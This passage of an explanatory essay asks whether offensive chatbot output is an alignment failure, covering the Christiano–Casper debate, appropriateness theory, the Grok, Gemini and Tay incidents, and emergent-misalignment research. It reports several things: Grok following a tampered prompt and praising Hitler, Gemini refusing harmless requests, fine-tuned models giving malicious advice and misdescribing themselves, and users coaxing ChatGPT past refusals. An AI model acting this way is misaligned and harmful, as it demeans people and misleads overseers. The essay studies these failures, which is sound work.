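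But demeaning people is different from offending them. The founder sketch offends many citizens, but the chatbot may help them with their tax forms as well as it helps anyone else. A chatbot can also demean a group politely. Jessica Dai, in The Gradient's *The Artificiality of Alignment*, asked ChatGPT and Claude to describe a female Asian student whose name began with M. One model called her Mei Ling and the other Mei Chen, and both described her as shy, studious and diligent. Two outputs are too few to show how common the stereotype was, but they illustrate how a developer could remove every slur and still leave the prejudice in place. The argument is a good reason to check how a model treats different groups, but complaints are a poor guide to that, because few people would complain publicly about a description like Mei Ling's.

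### Christiano, Casper and the fear of a backlash

Christiano objects to the label because of its consequences. He thinks alignment research matters chiefly because AI might otherwise cause an irreversible catastrophe such as human extinction, a risk he put at around 10 to 20% in 2022. Companies use the same research to make their chatbots extremely inoffensive, which frustrates some users. If those users come to equate alignment with inoffensiveness, they may turn against all alignment research, including the work on catastrophic risk. He therefore wants people to keep the technical problem of alignment separate from companies' decisions about what a chatbot may say.

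Some readers who replied to him thought the backlash had already begun. One pointed to Stable Diffusion 2.0, an image generator whose maker had retrained it on data without sexual content. The change angered many users and led some to train their own models. Another reader wanted OpenAI to tell users prominently that ChatGPT was aligned to raters OpenAI had selected, so that they would blame the company and not the idea of steering a model. The word "alignment" is ambiguous. *AI alignment is a dangerously overloaded term* reports informal Twitter polls in which people split about evenly between taking it to mean getting an AI to pursue the goals its makers choose and taking it to mean choosing the right goals. Such polls are weak evidence about the wider public.

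Stephen Casper, a researcher at MIT, accepts the warning about backlash but denies that preventing catastrophe is separate from fixing present problems. Casper argues that harms short of extinction matter in themselves, and that work on them also produces useful tools and laws. To make a recommender system go well, for example, its builders have to distinguish what people truly want from what they seem to want. Disputes over discriminatory AI could produce legal definitions of harm and a bureaucracy that slows the release of dangerous systems. Casper adds that people who work on extinction risk need allies, and that their neglect of present problems causes far more backlash than inoffensive chatbots do. Casper calls this "overwhelmingly clear", but the evidence in the post is mainly a few months of conversations with people who felt dismissed.

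In the comments, Christiano agreed with Casper's most important claims but clarified his own priorities. His organisation, the Alignment Research Center, was studying ways to detect when a model produces an output for abnormal internal reasons. He said that someone who mistook this for a way to stop self-driving cars from crashing would find many of his technical choices strange, and that trying to satisfy that person would make the research worse.

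Casper replied that any misaligned model will do bad things on some inputs, so a tool that finds dangerous faults should find ordinary ones too. Another participant countered that a tool for checking whether a model truthfully reports what it knows would do little for self-driving cars, which crash because they can't drive perfectly, not because they can and choose not to. Casper answered that the technique behind such a tool might still be useful elsewhere. By the end, they largely agreed that improving a general technique helps many applications, while refining it for one application may help only that one.

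The same distinction applies to offence. Getting a model to obey a rule against slurs when users try to trick it is good practice for getting it to obey more important rules. Deciding whether a sketch about a dead founder is insulting teaches us much less about preventing catastrophe, because almost everyone already agrees that extinction would be bad.

The two sides also disagree about whether researchers worried about extinction should ally with critics of bias. A commenter on Casper's post argued that many people who build AI see these critics as "annoying scolds and culture warriors", so the researchers might do better to avoid associating with them. Alexander, whose view is closer to Casper's, thinks that people who want less racist AI and people who fear being killed by AI should be on the same side, because neither group will get what it wants until companies can control their systems.

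Even if Christiano is right about the backlash, his argument is a reason to use the word "alignment" carefully. It does not show that offensive outputs are aligned, and some of them are misaligned by his own definition.

Researchers who measure misalignment often leave out mere offence. Several recent papers study emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in general. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) counts a response as misaligned if it shows malicious intent to harm or control humans, or promotes illegal or unethical actions, but not if it is only undesirable in a chatbot. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) uses a scale of harm on which mild insensitivity is a minor problem, normalising stereotypes is moderately harmful and endorsing discrimination is clearly harmful.

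The grading instructions in *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) include a category for views beyond the mainstream and exclude mainstream views on controversial topics. This may work well enough within one country. But mocking the founder could be mainstream in the user's country and far outside it in the founder's, so the grader would first have to decide which country's mainstream to use.

### Provocation and reputation

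Defenders of a developer may blame the user, arguing that the user set out to get an offensive output, that the chatbot would not have produced it in ordinary use, and that whoever sets out to cause a result is responsible for it. They conclude that the user misused the chatbot, and that the output no more shows a fault in it than a stabbing shows a fault in the kitchen knife. Narayanan and colleagues likewise call it "silly" to hold a developer responsible when a user tricks a chatbot into an insult, and they think RLHF has largely stopped chatbots from producing toxic text for unsuspecting users.

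This may settle who deserves the blame, but the developer can still have lost control. Unlike knife-makers, chatbot developers try to make a product that refuses some requests. It also matters how much effort the user needs. The chatbot's ordinary behaviour is probably fine if getting a slur takes fifty attempts and an elaborate fiction, but a user who gets one with a single plain request has not tricked it. The founder sketch took one plain request, so misuse would be a poor excuse if the developer had forbidden such sketches. However, the user chose to post the sketch online, and that caused most of the distress.

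A more cynical objection is that companies care about offence only because it embarrasses them. In an essay for The Gradient, Dai describes much alignment work as "product development in disguise". Companies need to sell chatbots, customers avoid embarrassing products, and RLHF is well suited to making a chatbot sound good, whether or not it is. Dai compares RLHF to the focus groups long used in product design. If that is why developers avoid offence, an offensive output looks like a commercial problem rather than an alignment failure.

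But a company's motive does not determine what kind of failure has occurred. A restaurant may keep its kitchen clean only to avoid bad reviews, but a dirty kitchen will still make people ill. The objection is more useful as a prediction about whom companies will listen to. They will listen more to a minister whose country has fifty million paying users than to a small stateless people that cannot threaten their revenue.

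### When opposite answers offend

Suppose the people killed in the alleged massacre belonged to a neighbouring nation. A user asks the chatbot whether the founder was a great man. Many citizens would take criticism of him as an insult, and many neighbours would be insulted by praise. This suggests an argument against treating offence as misalignment:

1. On some questions, every possible response offends somebody.
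2. If all offence is misalignment, no chatbot can be aligned on those questions.
3. A standard that no chatbot can meet is useless as a target.

The conclusion is that zero offence cannot be the target. A chatbot can offend people even by staying neutral or declining to answer, so the availability of those options does not refute the first premise. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, note that it is easy to find social media users who are outraged because a chatbot would not take a side. Their evidence is anecdotal, but a few such people are enough to support the premise.

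The argument refutes only the strictest version of the idea. A developer could still aim to cause as little offence as possible, and the table uses invented figures to show what would follow from that aim. The last two columns give the share of all people offended, first if the two nations are the same size and then if there are nine citizens for every neighbour.

| Response | Citizens offended | Neighbours offended | All, equal populations | All, nine to one |
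|---|---|---|---|---|
| Praise him | 0% | 90% | 45% | 9% |
| Condemn him | 80% | 0% | 40% | 72% |
| Give both accounts, with the evidence | 20% | 25% | 22.5% | 20.5% |
| Decline to answer | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |

If the two nations have equal populations, giving both accounts of the founder offends the fewest people. If there are nine citizens for every neighbour, praising him offends the fewest, even though it offends nine in ten of the neighbours, whose relatives he may have killed. A developer could instead minimise the higher of the two nations' rates of offence, and then giving both accounts is best whatever the populations. Causing as little offence as possible is therefore an achievable aim, but it is incomplete until someone decides how to measure offence across both nations.

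If the argument refuted every version of the idea that offence is an alignment failure, it would also imply that aligning AI with more than one person is pointless. Askell and colleagues pointed out that one AI very probably cannot be maximally aligned with any two people, whether or not anyone is offended, yet nobody concludes from this that the attempt is pointless.

Some offence is also avoidable. When the chatbot adds an insult to the pupil's plain summary of the founder's life, the developer could remove the insult without making the summary less useful, and hardly anyone would be offended by the removal. The argument therefore gives no reason to reject a rule against gratuitous offence.

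### True statements that offend

A related objection is that an aligned chatbot should answer factual questions truthfully, and some true answers offend people. If causing offence were enough to make an output misaligned, the chatbot would have to be dishonest to be aligned.

In a 2022 example from Alexander, ChatGPT would not acknowledge that men are taller than women on average. In his view, it gave "the inoffensive lie instead of the potentially offensive truth". He suspected that its raters were rewarding answers for being helpful, true and inoffensive. If the training was careless, he thought, penalising unhelpful answers would make false ones more likely, penalising false answers would make offensive ones more likely, and so on in a circle. He did not think the problem was insoluble, since some people give answers that are all three.

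The best reply to this objection is that a true statement can still be a bad response. If a pupil asks when the founder was born and the chatbot responds with a sneering account of the massacre, the account may be accurate, but the pupil did not ask for it and the sneer adds no information. The objection is therefore a much stronger defence of what a chatbot says in answer to a question than of its tone, or of facts it brings up for no reason.

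### Appropriateness as an alternative to alignment

Leibo and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, think alignment is the wrong frame for such problems. They say the idea of alignment began with the relationship between one person and one machine, and that researchers then extended it to whole societies by assuming that people share a deep objective they have not yet discovered. The clearest example is "coherent extrapolated volition", which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in 2004. Under his proposal, an AI would aim at what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be. If people do share such an objective, the minister and the delighted user probably disagree because at least one of them is mistaken.

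In *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome...*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) call the assumption behind this the Axiom of Rational Convergence. It holds that rational people would eventually agree if they had enough time, information and reasoning ability and were free from bias and coercion. They compare it to Euclid's axiom about parallel lines, which mathematicians can replace and still get a consistent geometry, one that suits a sphere instead of a plane. They think a theory of AI safety can likewise do without convergence. They argue that many disagreements persist even when people have more education and more time to think, and that societies hold together anyway because they have courts, legislatures and habits of compromise. They would therefore ask "How can we live together?" instead of asking how to align AI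 with human values.

The theory holds that people rely on a shared sense of what is appropriate, which they build up through sanctions. A sanction is any word or act that conveys approval or disapproval of what someone does. Some patterns of sanctioning become conventions, which people repeat because of precedent. When such a convention holds generally among strangers, the behaviour it encourages is a norm. Norms can be explicit, like laws, or implicit, like how far apart people stand when they talk. Close friends depend more on their own history together, so they can trade insults that would be unacceptable from a stranger.

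In this theory, people decide what to do by asking something like "what does a person like me do in this situation?" and completing the pattern from experience, much as a language model continues a text. A rule learned this way can feel equally binding whether it is vital or arbitrary. Leibo and colleagues use the political philosopher Michael Walzer's distinction between a "thick" morality, with the detail of one culture, and a "thin" morality of principles that cultures might share. People cannot easily tell which of their convictions are thin. To a citizen who grew up under the founder's portrait, mocking him may feel as wrong as stealing.

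Developers have the same difficulty. A company that tries to give its chatbot universal human values will probably include much of its own thick morality without noticing. Leibo and colleagues therefore worry that the search for one correct set of values can become coercive, with one group imposing its values on others while believing it has found the truth.

Leibo and colleagues would judge a chatbot by whether it fits the norms of the setting where it is used. A mildly offensive joke may be fine from a comedy-writing assistant and unacceptable from a technical support assistant. Needless refusals are failures too. They attribute much of the problem to missing context. Users know who they are and why they are using the chatbot, but the chatbot may have only the text of the request. Developers therefore make it sound like a customer service representative everywhere. The result is a "lowest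 common denominator" model that is meant to please everyone but pleases nobody. They propose instead many specialised systems, which different communities would customise and keep correcting, under several overlapping authorities.

The theory deals well with some of the cases that are difficult for the alignment definitions. The founder sketch can be appropriate from a comedy assistant in a private conversation and inappropriate from a homework assistant in the founder's country, and nobody has to declare one country's sense of humour correct. The emphasis on context also shows how a developer that crudely bans offensive words could silence the people it means to protect. Leibo and colleagues cite research in which posts by drag queens received high toxicity scores because they contained words that sound insulting to outsiders but are playful within the community.

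Leibo and colleagues also think a healthy society has to keep people engaged when they lose a dispute, since any decision about a shared system creates winners and losers. So a developer that allows the sketch could still explain the decision to the offended country and give its citizens a way to contest it.

Leibo and colleagues' criticism of alignment is less convincing when applied to the whole field. Intent alignment does not assume that humanity shares any values, since it needs only an operator who wants something. LaCroix expects principals to conflict, and Sorensen and colleagues want AI to serve people who disagree. Leibo and colleagues recognise work like Sorensen's as an exception, but their main complaint is that it mostly tries to make one system represent many views, when they would prefer many systems. This disagreement is more about design than about whether people's values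 converge.

The theory also has trouble when an output moves between settings whose norms conflict. The sketch began in a private conversation and ended up in the newspapers of a country where nobody had asked for it. Leibo and colleagues expect such conflicts and look to institutions to manage them. One of their examples is a religious baker who refuses to make a cake for a same-sex wedding. A baker and a couple in the same country can go to the same court, but it is much less clear which institution could settle a quarrel between a government and a foreign software company, or why both sides would accept its ruling.

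A more serious problem is that bad behaviour can be appropriate. Leibo and colleagues acknowledge this, noting that people once considered the practices of slavery appropriate, and that norms against political discussion can hide how unpopular an authoritarian regime is. Suppose the founder's successors jail satirists. A chatbot that learned local norms from visible approval and disapproval would learn that satire is wrong, because people who enjoy it would be afraid to show it. To object to that, a developer needs a standard independent of local norms.

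Leibo and colleagues propose that the company that makes the underlying model stay responsible for fundamental safety, ethical and legal safeguards, while communities adapt the rest. But someone has to choose those safeguards, and the worry about imposing values applies to that choice too. They consider an extremist social network that instructs its chatbot to deny the Holocaust. They say that whether the model's maker should prevent this depends on the circumstances and the law.

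The massacre question is even harder for Leibo and colleagues, because they largely reject the distinction between fact and opinion. They hold that communities have their own norms about what counts as good evidence, and that these vary between cultures like any other norms. They do separate disagreements that better information might resolve from those that come from incompatible values, which leaves some room for correcting a factual error. But if the founder's country teaches its children to trust official histories over foreign archives, the theory gives a chatbot little reason to prefer the archives. Leibo and colleagues deny that this is relativism and call it "pragmatism in the face of value pluralism", since researchers can rigorously study which practices keep the peace. That justifies studying those practices, but it gives a chatbot no reason to tell a victim's grandchild the truth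 when a falsehood would keep the peace better.

Finally, appropriateness is mainly a judgment about behaviour, so it can miss what a system is trying to do. An honest mistake and a disregard for instructions can lead to the same sketch, but a developer would need to fix them differently. Alexander raised a more worrying possibility, that a capable AI might behave well while people were watching and misbehave later. Such a system would seem appropriate whenever anyone checked. Leibo and colleagues would rely on strong institutions to stop any person or machine from gathering too much power. Those institutions would still need to find out whether an AI was really trying to follow its rules, which is a question of intent alignment.

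## Finding out why a model gave offence

A chatbot may insult the founder because a user asked it to, because a developer wrote a careless instruction, or because its training made it generally hostile. Each cause needs a different fix, and the insult alone rarely reveals the cause. The questions below help narrow the possibilities, starting with the easiest to answer. An output can have more than one cause, so a developer should usually ask every question.

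| Question | What the answer suggests | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Does the output recur? | If it does, the system has a tendency; if not, it may be a chance result | Investigate a tendency; for a rare output, estimate how many users will still meet it |
| Did the user ask for it? | If so, the developer may have meant to allow it; if not, the fault is in the system | Set a rule for such requests, or keep looking for the fault |
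| Did the developer's instructions cause it? | If the output stops when the developer deletes an instruction, yes; if it continues, suspect the training | Rewrite the instruction, or retrain |
| Is it false? | If so, the model may have poor information, or an instruction may be overriding good information | Correct the claim, whatever its tone |
| Does it demean people, criticise a belief or take a side in a dispute? | Demeaning text suggests learned prejudice or a hostile style; one-sidedness suggests lopsided data; criticism may be no fault at all | Remove the insult, describe the dispute, leave fair criticism alone |
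| Does it come with other bad behaviour? | If so, training may have changed the model's general character | Test widely and examine the recent training data |

### Running the checks

Chatbots pick their words partly at random, so one request can produce many replies. Suppose the chatbot insults the founder in 1% of its answers when pupils ask for a plain summary of his life. A developer who repeats the request ten times has only about a 10% chance of seeing an insult, and would need about 300 repetitions for a 95% chance. Yet if a million pupils ask, about 10,000 will get an insult.

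The developer should vary the question as well as repeat it. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), researchers trained a small open model on wrong career advice and then asked it 44 questions. The rate of misaligned answers varied so much between questions that a test with only one or two could have been badly misleading.

To find out how much the user contributed, the developer can make the same request in plain words, without coaxing. Gaumond and Wittes (2023), in *It Was Smart for an AI*, describe trying to get ChatGPT to write a song that demeaned women. It refused or wrote something uplifting until the seventh attempt, when it partly gave way. That suggests weak resistance to pressure more than a habit of demeaning women. On a social network, strangers' posts may also influence a chatbot that reads the whole thread.

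A developer can test each instruction by running the same requests with and without it, which engineers call ablation. If deleting one instruction cuts the rate of insults from 30% to 2%, that instruction explains most of the problem. Deleting one at a time can miss the cause when either of two instructions is enough to produce the insult, so the developer should also try removing several together.

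Asking the chatbot for an explanation instead can be misleading. When Wittes did this in a podcast interview, ChatGPT answered that it would not produce bigoted material again, but Gaumond then repeated her experiments and got worse material.

Judging whether an output is false or demeaning requires people who know the history and the language. Their judgment affects how the developer should fix the problem, because softening the tone of a false claim does not correct it.

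### Grok in 2025

On 14 May 2025, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, spent a few hours bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa to users who had not asked about it. The phrase refers to a false claim that white South Africans are the victims of a genocide. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) gives the example of a baseball podcast that asked for a player's statistics. SpaceDaily reported that one of Grok's replies attributed the behaviour to an instruction from xAI.

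When a model raises the same topic in unrelated conversations, that is evidence that the cause lies in its instructions. xAI gave this explanation for Grok's behaviour, blaming an "unauthorized modification" to its system prompt, the hidden text that precedes each conversation. The change directed Grok to give a particular response on a political topic. According to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025), xAI said the change had bypassed its review process. The company reversed it and promised to publish the system prompt, tighten the checks on employees and set up a round-the-clock monitoring team.

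By xAI's account, Grok roughly followed its prompt, and the failure was in who could edit that prompt, so training the model to be less bigoted would have been the wrong remedy. Grok's replies followed the wishes of whoever changed the prompt but broke the company's stated policies, so whether it was misaligned with its developer depends on who counts as the developer. Outsiders had only xAI's word for this account. Because Musk himself had accused South Africa's leaders of promoting genocide against white people, a company statement could not settle whose wishes the instruction reflected.

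The Decoder (2025) reports that xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change for an incident in February. If both explanations were right, xAI had not fixed its review process after the February incident. Grok had also questioned the historical consensus on the Holocaust's death toll, and xAI had not clarified whether the May change had caused that too.

The next failure, which was more complicated, began late on 7 July, when xAI updated some of the code behind Grok. The following day Grok praised Adolf Hitler, posted antisemitic replies and called itself "MechaHitler". Users and the Anti-Defamation League, an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, complained. At first xAI dealt with the posts rather than their cause. Bloomberg Government's *Musk's xAI Working to Remove Grok's 'Inappropriate' Posts* (2025) quotes a statement that it was removing posts and had acted to block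 hate speech before Grok could post it. By then the update had been live for 16 hours, and xAI had paused Grok's replies.

Musk said that Grok had been too compliant with users, but that can't be the whole explanation. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) notes that some of the replies came without any prompting. xAI's engineers then ran ablations and traced the behaviour to old instructions that the update had brought back by accident. These encouraged Grok to be blunt at the risk of offending people, to match the tone of the post it was answering, and to be engaging. Together they led it to reinforce whatever was already in a thread, including hate speech. xAI removed the old code, restructured the system and published the new prompt.

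The instruction in May had named the topic, but none of the lines that xAI blamed in July mentioned Jews or Hitler, so the content must have come from other posts or from the model's training. In NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, similarly pointed to the unfiltered internet text in such models' training, and said that the models do not understand their system prompts precisely. Deleting the bad lines would therefore stop the behaviour but leave the learned material in place, and another careless instruction might bring it out again.

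Grok insulted national leaders in the same week. On 8 July it posted a string of vulgar insults against Donald Tusk, the Polish prime minister, over his support for recounting votes in the presidential election. Brussels Signal's *Polish minister ponders X ban after expletive-ridden posts by Musk’s Grok chatbot* (2025) reports that it called him a traitor. The faulty update was live for 16 hours, covering most of that day in Poland, so the old instructions are a likely cause. However, xAI's explanation concentrated on the extremist posts.

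Krzysztof Gawkowski, Poland's digital affairs minister, said he would consider switching off X. He also wrote to the European Commission asking for an investigation under the EU's Digital Services Act, as Agence Europe's *Poland officially asks EU to use DSA to investigate anti-Semitic posts* reports. "Freedom of speech belongs to humans, not to artificial intelligence," he told a radio station, according to Wlodarczak-Semczuk's (2025) *Poland to report Musk's chatbot Grok to EU for offensive comments*.

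The Turkish case was close to the founder sketch. On 9 July an Ankara court blocked some of Grok's posts after authorities complained of insults to President Erdogan, to religious values and to Mustafa Kemal Ataturk, the founder of modern Turkey. According to Reuters' *Turkey blocks X's Grok content for alleged insults to Erdogan, religious values* (2025), Grok reportedly produced them when asked certain questions in Turkish. The authorities had identified about 50 posts, and a minister said Turkey would ban Grok entirely if necessary. In September a court ordered Grok's whole X account blocked, but nobody had enforced the order when Nazli reported it in *Turkey blocks access to Grok’s X account* (2025).

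The Turkish complaint grouped abuse of a living politician, disrespect for a dead one and insults to religion. A developer would need to separate them, because a reply that swears at the president needs a different fix from one that criticises Ataturk's record. The court order is weak evidence of which posts were abusive, because Turkish authorities block so much online content. Global Voices' *Turkey becomes the first to censor AI chatbot Grok* (2025) cites a 2023 report that listed 219,059 blocked web addresses. The Polish abuse is easier to classify, since vulgar name-calling adds nothing to an argument about recounts.

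According to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance*, the Commission began investigating in January 2026 whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks from Grok, which people had been using extensively to make nude images of women and children. Such images are worse than offensive because they harm the people they depict. The users' requests help explain how the images came about, but given that harm, they don't excuse a system that makes them.

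### Overcorrection and imitation

In February 2024, Google's Gemini gave offence because of Google's attempt to avoid giving it. When users asked for pictures of people from history, some of the pictures showed Black and Asian soldiers in German uniforms from the Second World War. Some critics objected to the false history, and others complained that Gemini was reluctant to depict white people at all. Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people while it worked on the problem. Google said it had tuned the system to show a range of people, without allowing for requests where a range was plainly wrong. The model had also become more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests.

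The pictures were historically inaccurate because of the developer's tuning, and users hadn't asked for the inaccuracy. More caution would have made the problem worse. The tuning needed to distinguish a request for a picture of a doctor, who could be anyone, from a request for one of a German soldier in 1943.

Gaumond and Wittes found a comparable error in ChatGPT a year earlier. Gaumond asked it to continue a story about a German train driver in 1942. ChatGPT said the train carried troops, supplies and civilians, and did not mention Jews even after several hints. Gaumond and Wittes suspected that rules against hateful content had made the subject taboo, in which case a precaution meant to protect Jews had led ChatGPT to leave them out of a story about the Holocaust.

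The best-known early case is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in March 2016 and withdrew within a day, after users got it to post racist and antisemitic messages. Microsoft apologised and blamed a coordinated attack that exploited a weakness it had overlooked. Some of the messages repeated what users had written. The users were responsible for much of the content, but Microsoft had built a system that would repeat it in public. Nine years later Grok, a far more capable system, showed a similar weakness when it echoed extremist threads.

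### When hostility spreads

All these companies gave narrow explanations, such as a bad instruction or an attack by users. More worryingly, an insult could be a symptom of a change in the whole model. The main evidence for this is emergent misalignment, which Jan Betley and colleagues discovered in 2025. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4o to write code with security flaws, and it began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code.

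OpenAI's researchers reproduced the effect in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* and extended it to bad advice. They generated 6,000 questions in each of several fields, including health, law and car maintenance, with correct and incorrect answers to every question. They then trained a separate copy of GPT-4o on each set of answers and tested every copy on 44 questions chosen to reveal misalignment. Only the copies trained on incorrect answers became broadly misaligned. When asked for ways to make money quickly, a copy trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank.

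To find out why, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into patterns, called features, that people can often interpret. They looked for features that had become more active after the bad training, then strengthened or weakened them. One had an especially large effect. Strengthening it made the ordinary GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and weakening it suppressed such answers in the misaligned copies. This feature, which the researchers named the "toxic persona", was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) gives a Nazi war criminal and a fictional villain as examples.

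One possible explanation is that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character during pretraining, including cruel ones. Training it on bad advice would then strengthen the characters who would give such advice, because imitating them helps the model predict the training answers. Those characters would have other bad habits too, which would appear in unrelated conversations. If this is right, an unprovoked insult could be one sign of a much wider change in the model.

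*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in four open models. After training on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, the models gave misaligned answers 17% to 35% of the time, against less than 0.5% after training on good advice. Features associated with mockery and manipulation became stronger, while those associated with refusal and empathetic language became weaker. Strengthening one feature in one model raised the rate to 62%. These rates come from only eight questions, with 30 answers to each, so they are weak evidence of how often ordinary users would meet such replies.

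Training a model on factual errors can also make its language offensive. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026), researchers trained GPT-4o on wrong answers to trivia questions and scored its replies with an automated toxicity classifier. The version trained on 800 examples had the highest average score, 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1.

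It is unclear how often this happens outside the laboratory. The training sets were artificial, and language models wrote most of them. Vetter and colleagues also tried human-written web documents about villains and domination. These did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, although question-and-answer pairs that a model wrote from the same material did. In OpenAI's experiments with mixed data, misaligned answers appeared only when between 25% and 75% of the examples were bad. The toxic persona feature was already more active at 5%, so monitoring it might give a developer some warning.

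The damage was also easy to repair. OpenAI's researchers further trained the insecure-code copy on 120 examples of secure code, which almost eliminated the misaligned answers. On a broader set of tests, some bad behaviours fell but stayed slightly above their original level.

*Replicating the Emergent Misalignment model suggests it is unfiltered, not unaligned* offers a milder explanation, that the insecure-code training broke the restraints OpenAI had added and the model was reverting to something like ordinary internet text. When the researchers repeated the training, the model's replies were chatty, opinionated and sometimes blank, but not especially malicious. GPT-4o judged them much more likely to be human writing than its own replies. If this explanation is right, an insult from such a model would show that it had lost its restraints, not that it had become malicious.

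One of the original discoverers replied that the proper comparison was with a model trained on secure code. That model had also become less coherent, but it was not misaligned. OpenAI's researchers also tested a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training. It behaved badly only in a few narrow areas until they trained it on incorrect advice, so missing restraints were not enough to produce the broad effect. The test isn't decisive, because even that version had been trained to act as a helpful assistant, not just to imitate internet text.

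### Whether rudeness and hostile aims come apart

An experiment with swearing separates manner from content better than most experiments do. The pseudonymous researcher megasilverfist found that training on profanity could cause emergent misalignment, but of a qualitatively different kind from that in other misaligned models. The training data consisted of factual answers rewritten with swear words but otherwise meant to stay the same. An automated judge gave many of the resulting model's answers very low scores, even after the researcher instructed it to ignore profanity. Among the 75 lowest-scoring answers, the researcher found only 10 that were clearly malicious. Most of the others sounded like a person who swears a lot. One person's reading of 75 answers is limited evidence, but it suggests that automated judges can score rudeness as misalignment. Because some answers were malicious,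 the training may also have made the model somewhat more hostile.

A model can give discriminatory answers even if its training data contains nothing hostile. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) describes models trained only on examples that were appropriate in their own settings. Their failure rates on tests of gender equality rose from 0.6–3.4% to 29–51%, because they carried a behaviour from a setting where it was fine into one where it was not. Searching the training data for prejudice would not have shown a developer anything to remove.

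A misaligned model can also be civil. OpenAI's researchers trained some copies of a model on cartoonishly bad advice and others on subtly wrong advice that sounded competent. The copies trained on subtly wrong advice gave fewer satirical or absurd answers and recommended fewer illegal acts, but their overall misalignment scores were slightly higher. Part of that gap may come from the scoring, since the grader classed satirical answers as incoherent instead of misaligned. Even so, a developer who watched only for rude replies could easily have missed the misalignment in these copies.

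Evidence from inside models also suggests that there are several kinds of bad behaviour. In GPT-4o, strengthening the toxic persona feature produced more illegal recommendations but no more factual errors, whereas strengthening a sarcasm feature did produce factual errors. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes a test in which models answered a questionnaire about moral values while playing eight toxic characters. The characters gave low scores to care and fairness, but none reproduced the answers of models trained on insecure code. The researchers think this training weakens the model's usual assistant character rather than simply replacing it with a toxic one.

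None of these experiments observes an aim directly. Graders score what a model writes, and a model may declare a wish to rule the world because it is completing a villain's speech. A model's description of itself does not settle what it aims at either. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, researchers asked six misaligned versions of one model whether they were more like an aligned AI or a misaligned one. The versions trained on bad medical, financial or sports advice almost always chose the misaligned description. Those trained on insecure code, legal advice or security advice chose the aligned description every time, although they gave at least one harmful reply in ten attempts to between 65% and 97% of the test questions.

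The practical way to find out why a model gave offence is to measure each behaviour separately. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 3,202 test items that gives separate scores for abusive language, discrimination, hostility to humanity, deception and four other behaviours. It compares each model before and after new training, and leaves out questions on the subject of that training. They applied it to eight open models and 13 training sets, and found that models with similar overall rates of misalignment could behave very differently. They trained each model only once on each set, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

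If a model insults the founder unprovoked and no instruction explains it, the developer could run tests like these on the versions from before and after the latest training. If only abusive language has increased, the fault may be stylistic, and a narrow correction may be enough. If the model has also become more likely to deceive or give dangerous advice, the developer should withdraw it and look for the training data that caused the change.

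## Measuring who is offended and how much they disagree

A developer that knows why its chatbot mocked the founder still has to find out how many people the sketch offended. It cannot learn this from complaints, because people who were not offended do not write in. Researchers instead run rater studies, in which they ask people from different backgrounds the same question about the same material and compare the answers.

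### How a rater study works

How much disagreement a study finds depends largely on the material people rate. For *PluriHarms* (2026), 100 paid raters each scored 150 prompts for harm from 0 to 100, and they disagreed most about prompts of middling to fairly high harm. Researchers who want to study disagreement therefore choose borderline material. For *D3CODE*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) chose 4,554 English social media comments: half mainly because earlier raters had disagreed about them, 40% because they named groups defined by gender, sexual orientation or religion, and 10% because they expressed moral sentiments. Such a set can show where people disagree, but not how often they would disagree about a chatbot's ordinary replies.

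The team recruited 4,309 people in 21 countries, which it grouped into eight regions, and limited the share of men, women and young adults in each region. Every rater labelled 40 comments and answered a few control questions about plainly inoffensive text, and the team dropped anyone who failed one. Each comment received at least three ratings from every region. Raters could also answer that they did not understand a comment, which helped separate confusion from opinion.

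The wording of the question also affects the ratings. Davani and colleagues used a five-point scale from "not offensive at all" to "extremely offensive". Half the raters also saw a definition of extremely offensive language as profanity or very rude language meant to insult a particular person or group. The definition narrowed the differences between regions but did not remove them. It would also exclude some of what angers people, such as a courteous denial of the founder's massacre.

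In *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) asked raters how harmful they found each AI-generated image and how harmful other people would find it. On average, raters thought the images more harmful to others than to themselves. If researchers ask only whether the founder sketch "is offensive", some people will report their own reaction and others will guess at other people's.

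Finally, researchers record who each rater is. Davani and colleagues noted age, gender, country and self-reported social status, and had raters complete a 36-statement questionnaire about their moral values. The team could then check whether people from one country reacted alike because of where they lived or what they valued.

### What the cross-cultural studies found

Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness*, compared these ratings by region. On a scale from 0 to 4, the average was 1.19 in Arab countries and 1.13 in Latin America, but 0.80 in Oceania and in the East Asian group that the researchers call the Sinosphere. Ratings differed significantly in 25 of the 28 pairs of regions, and the differences persisted when the team accounted for age, gender or social status. Still, the largest gap was less than half a point.

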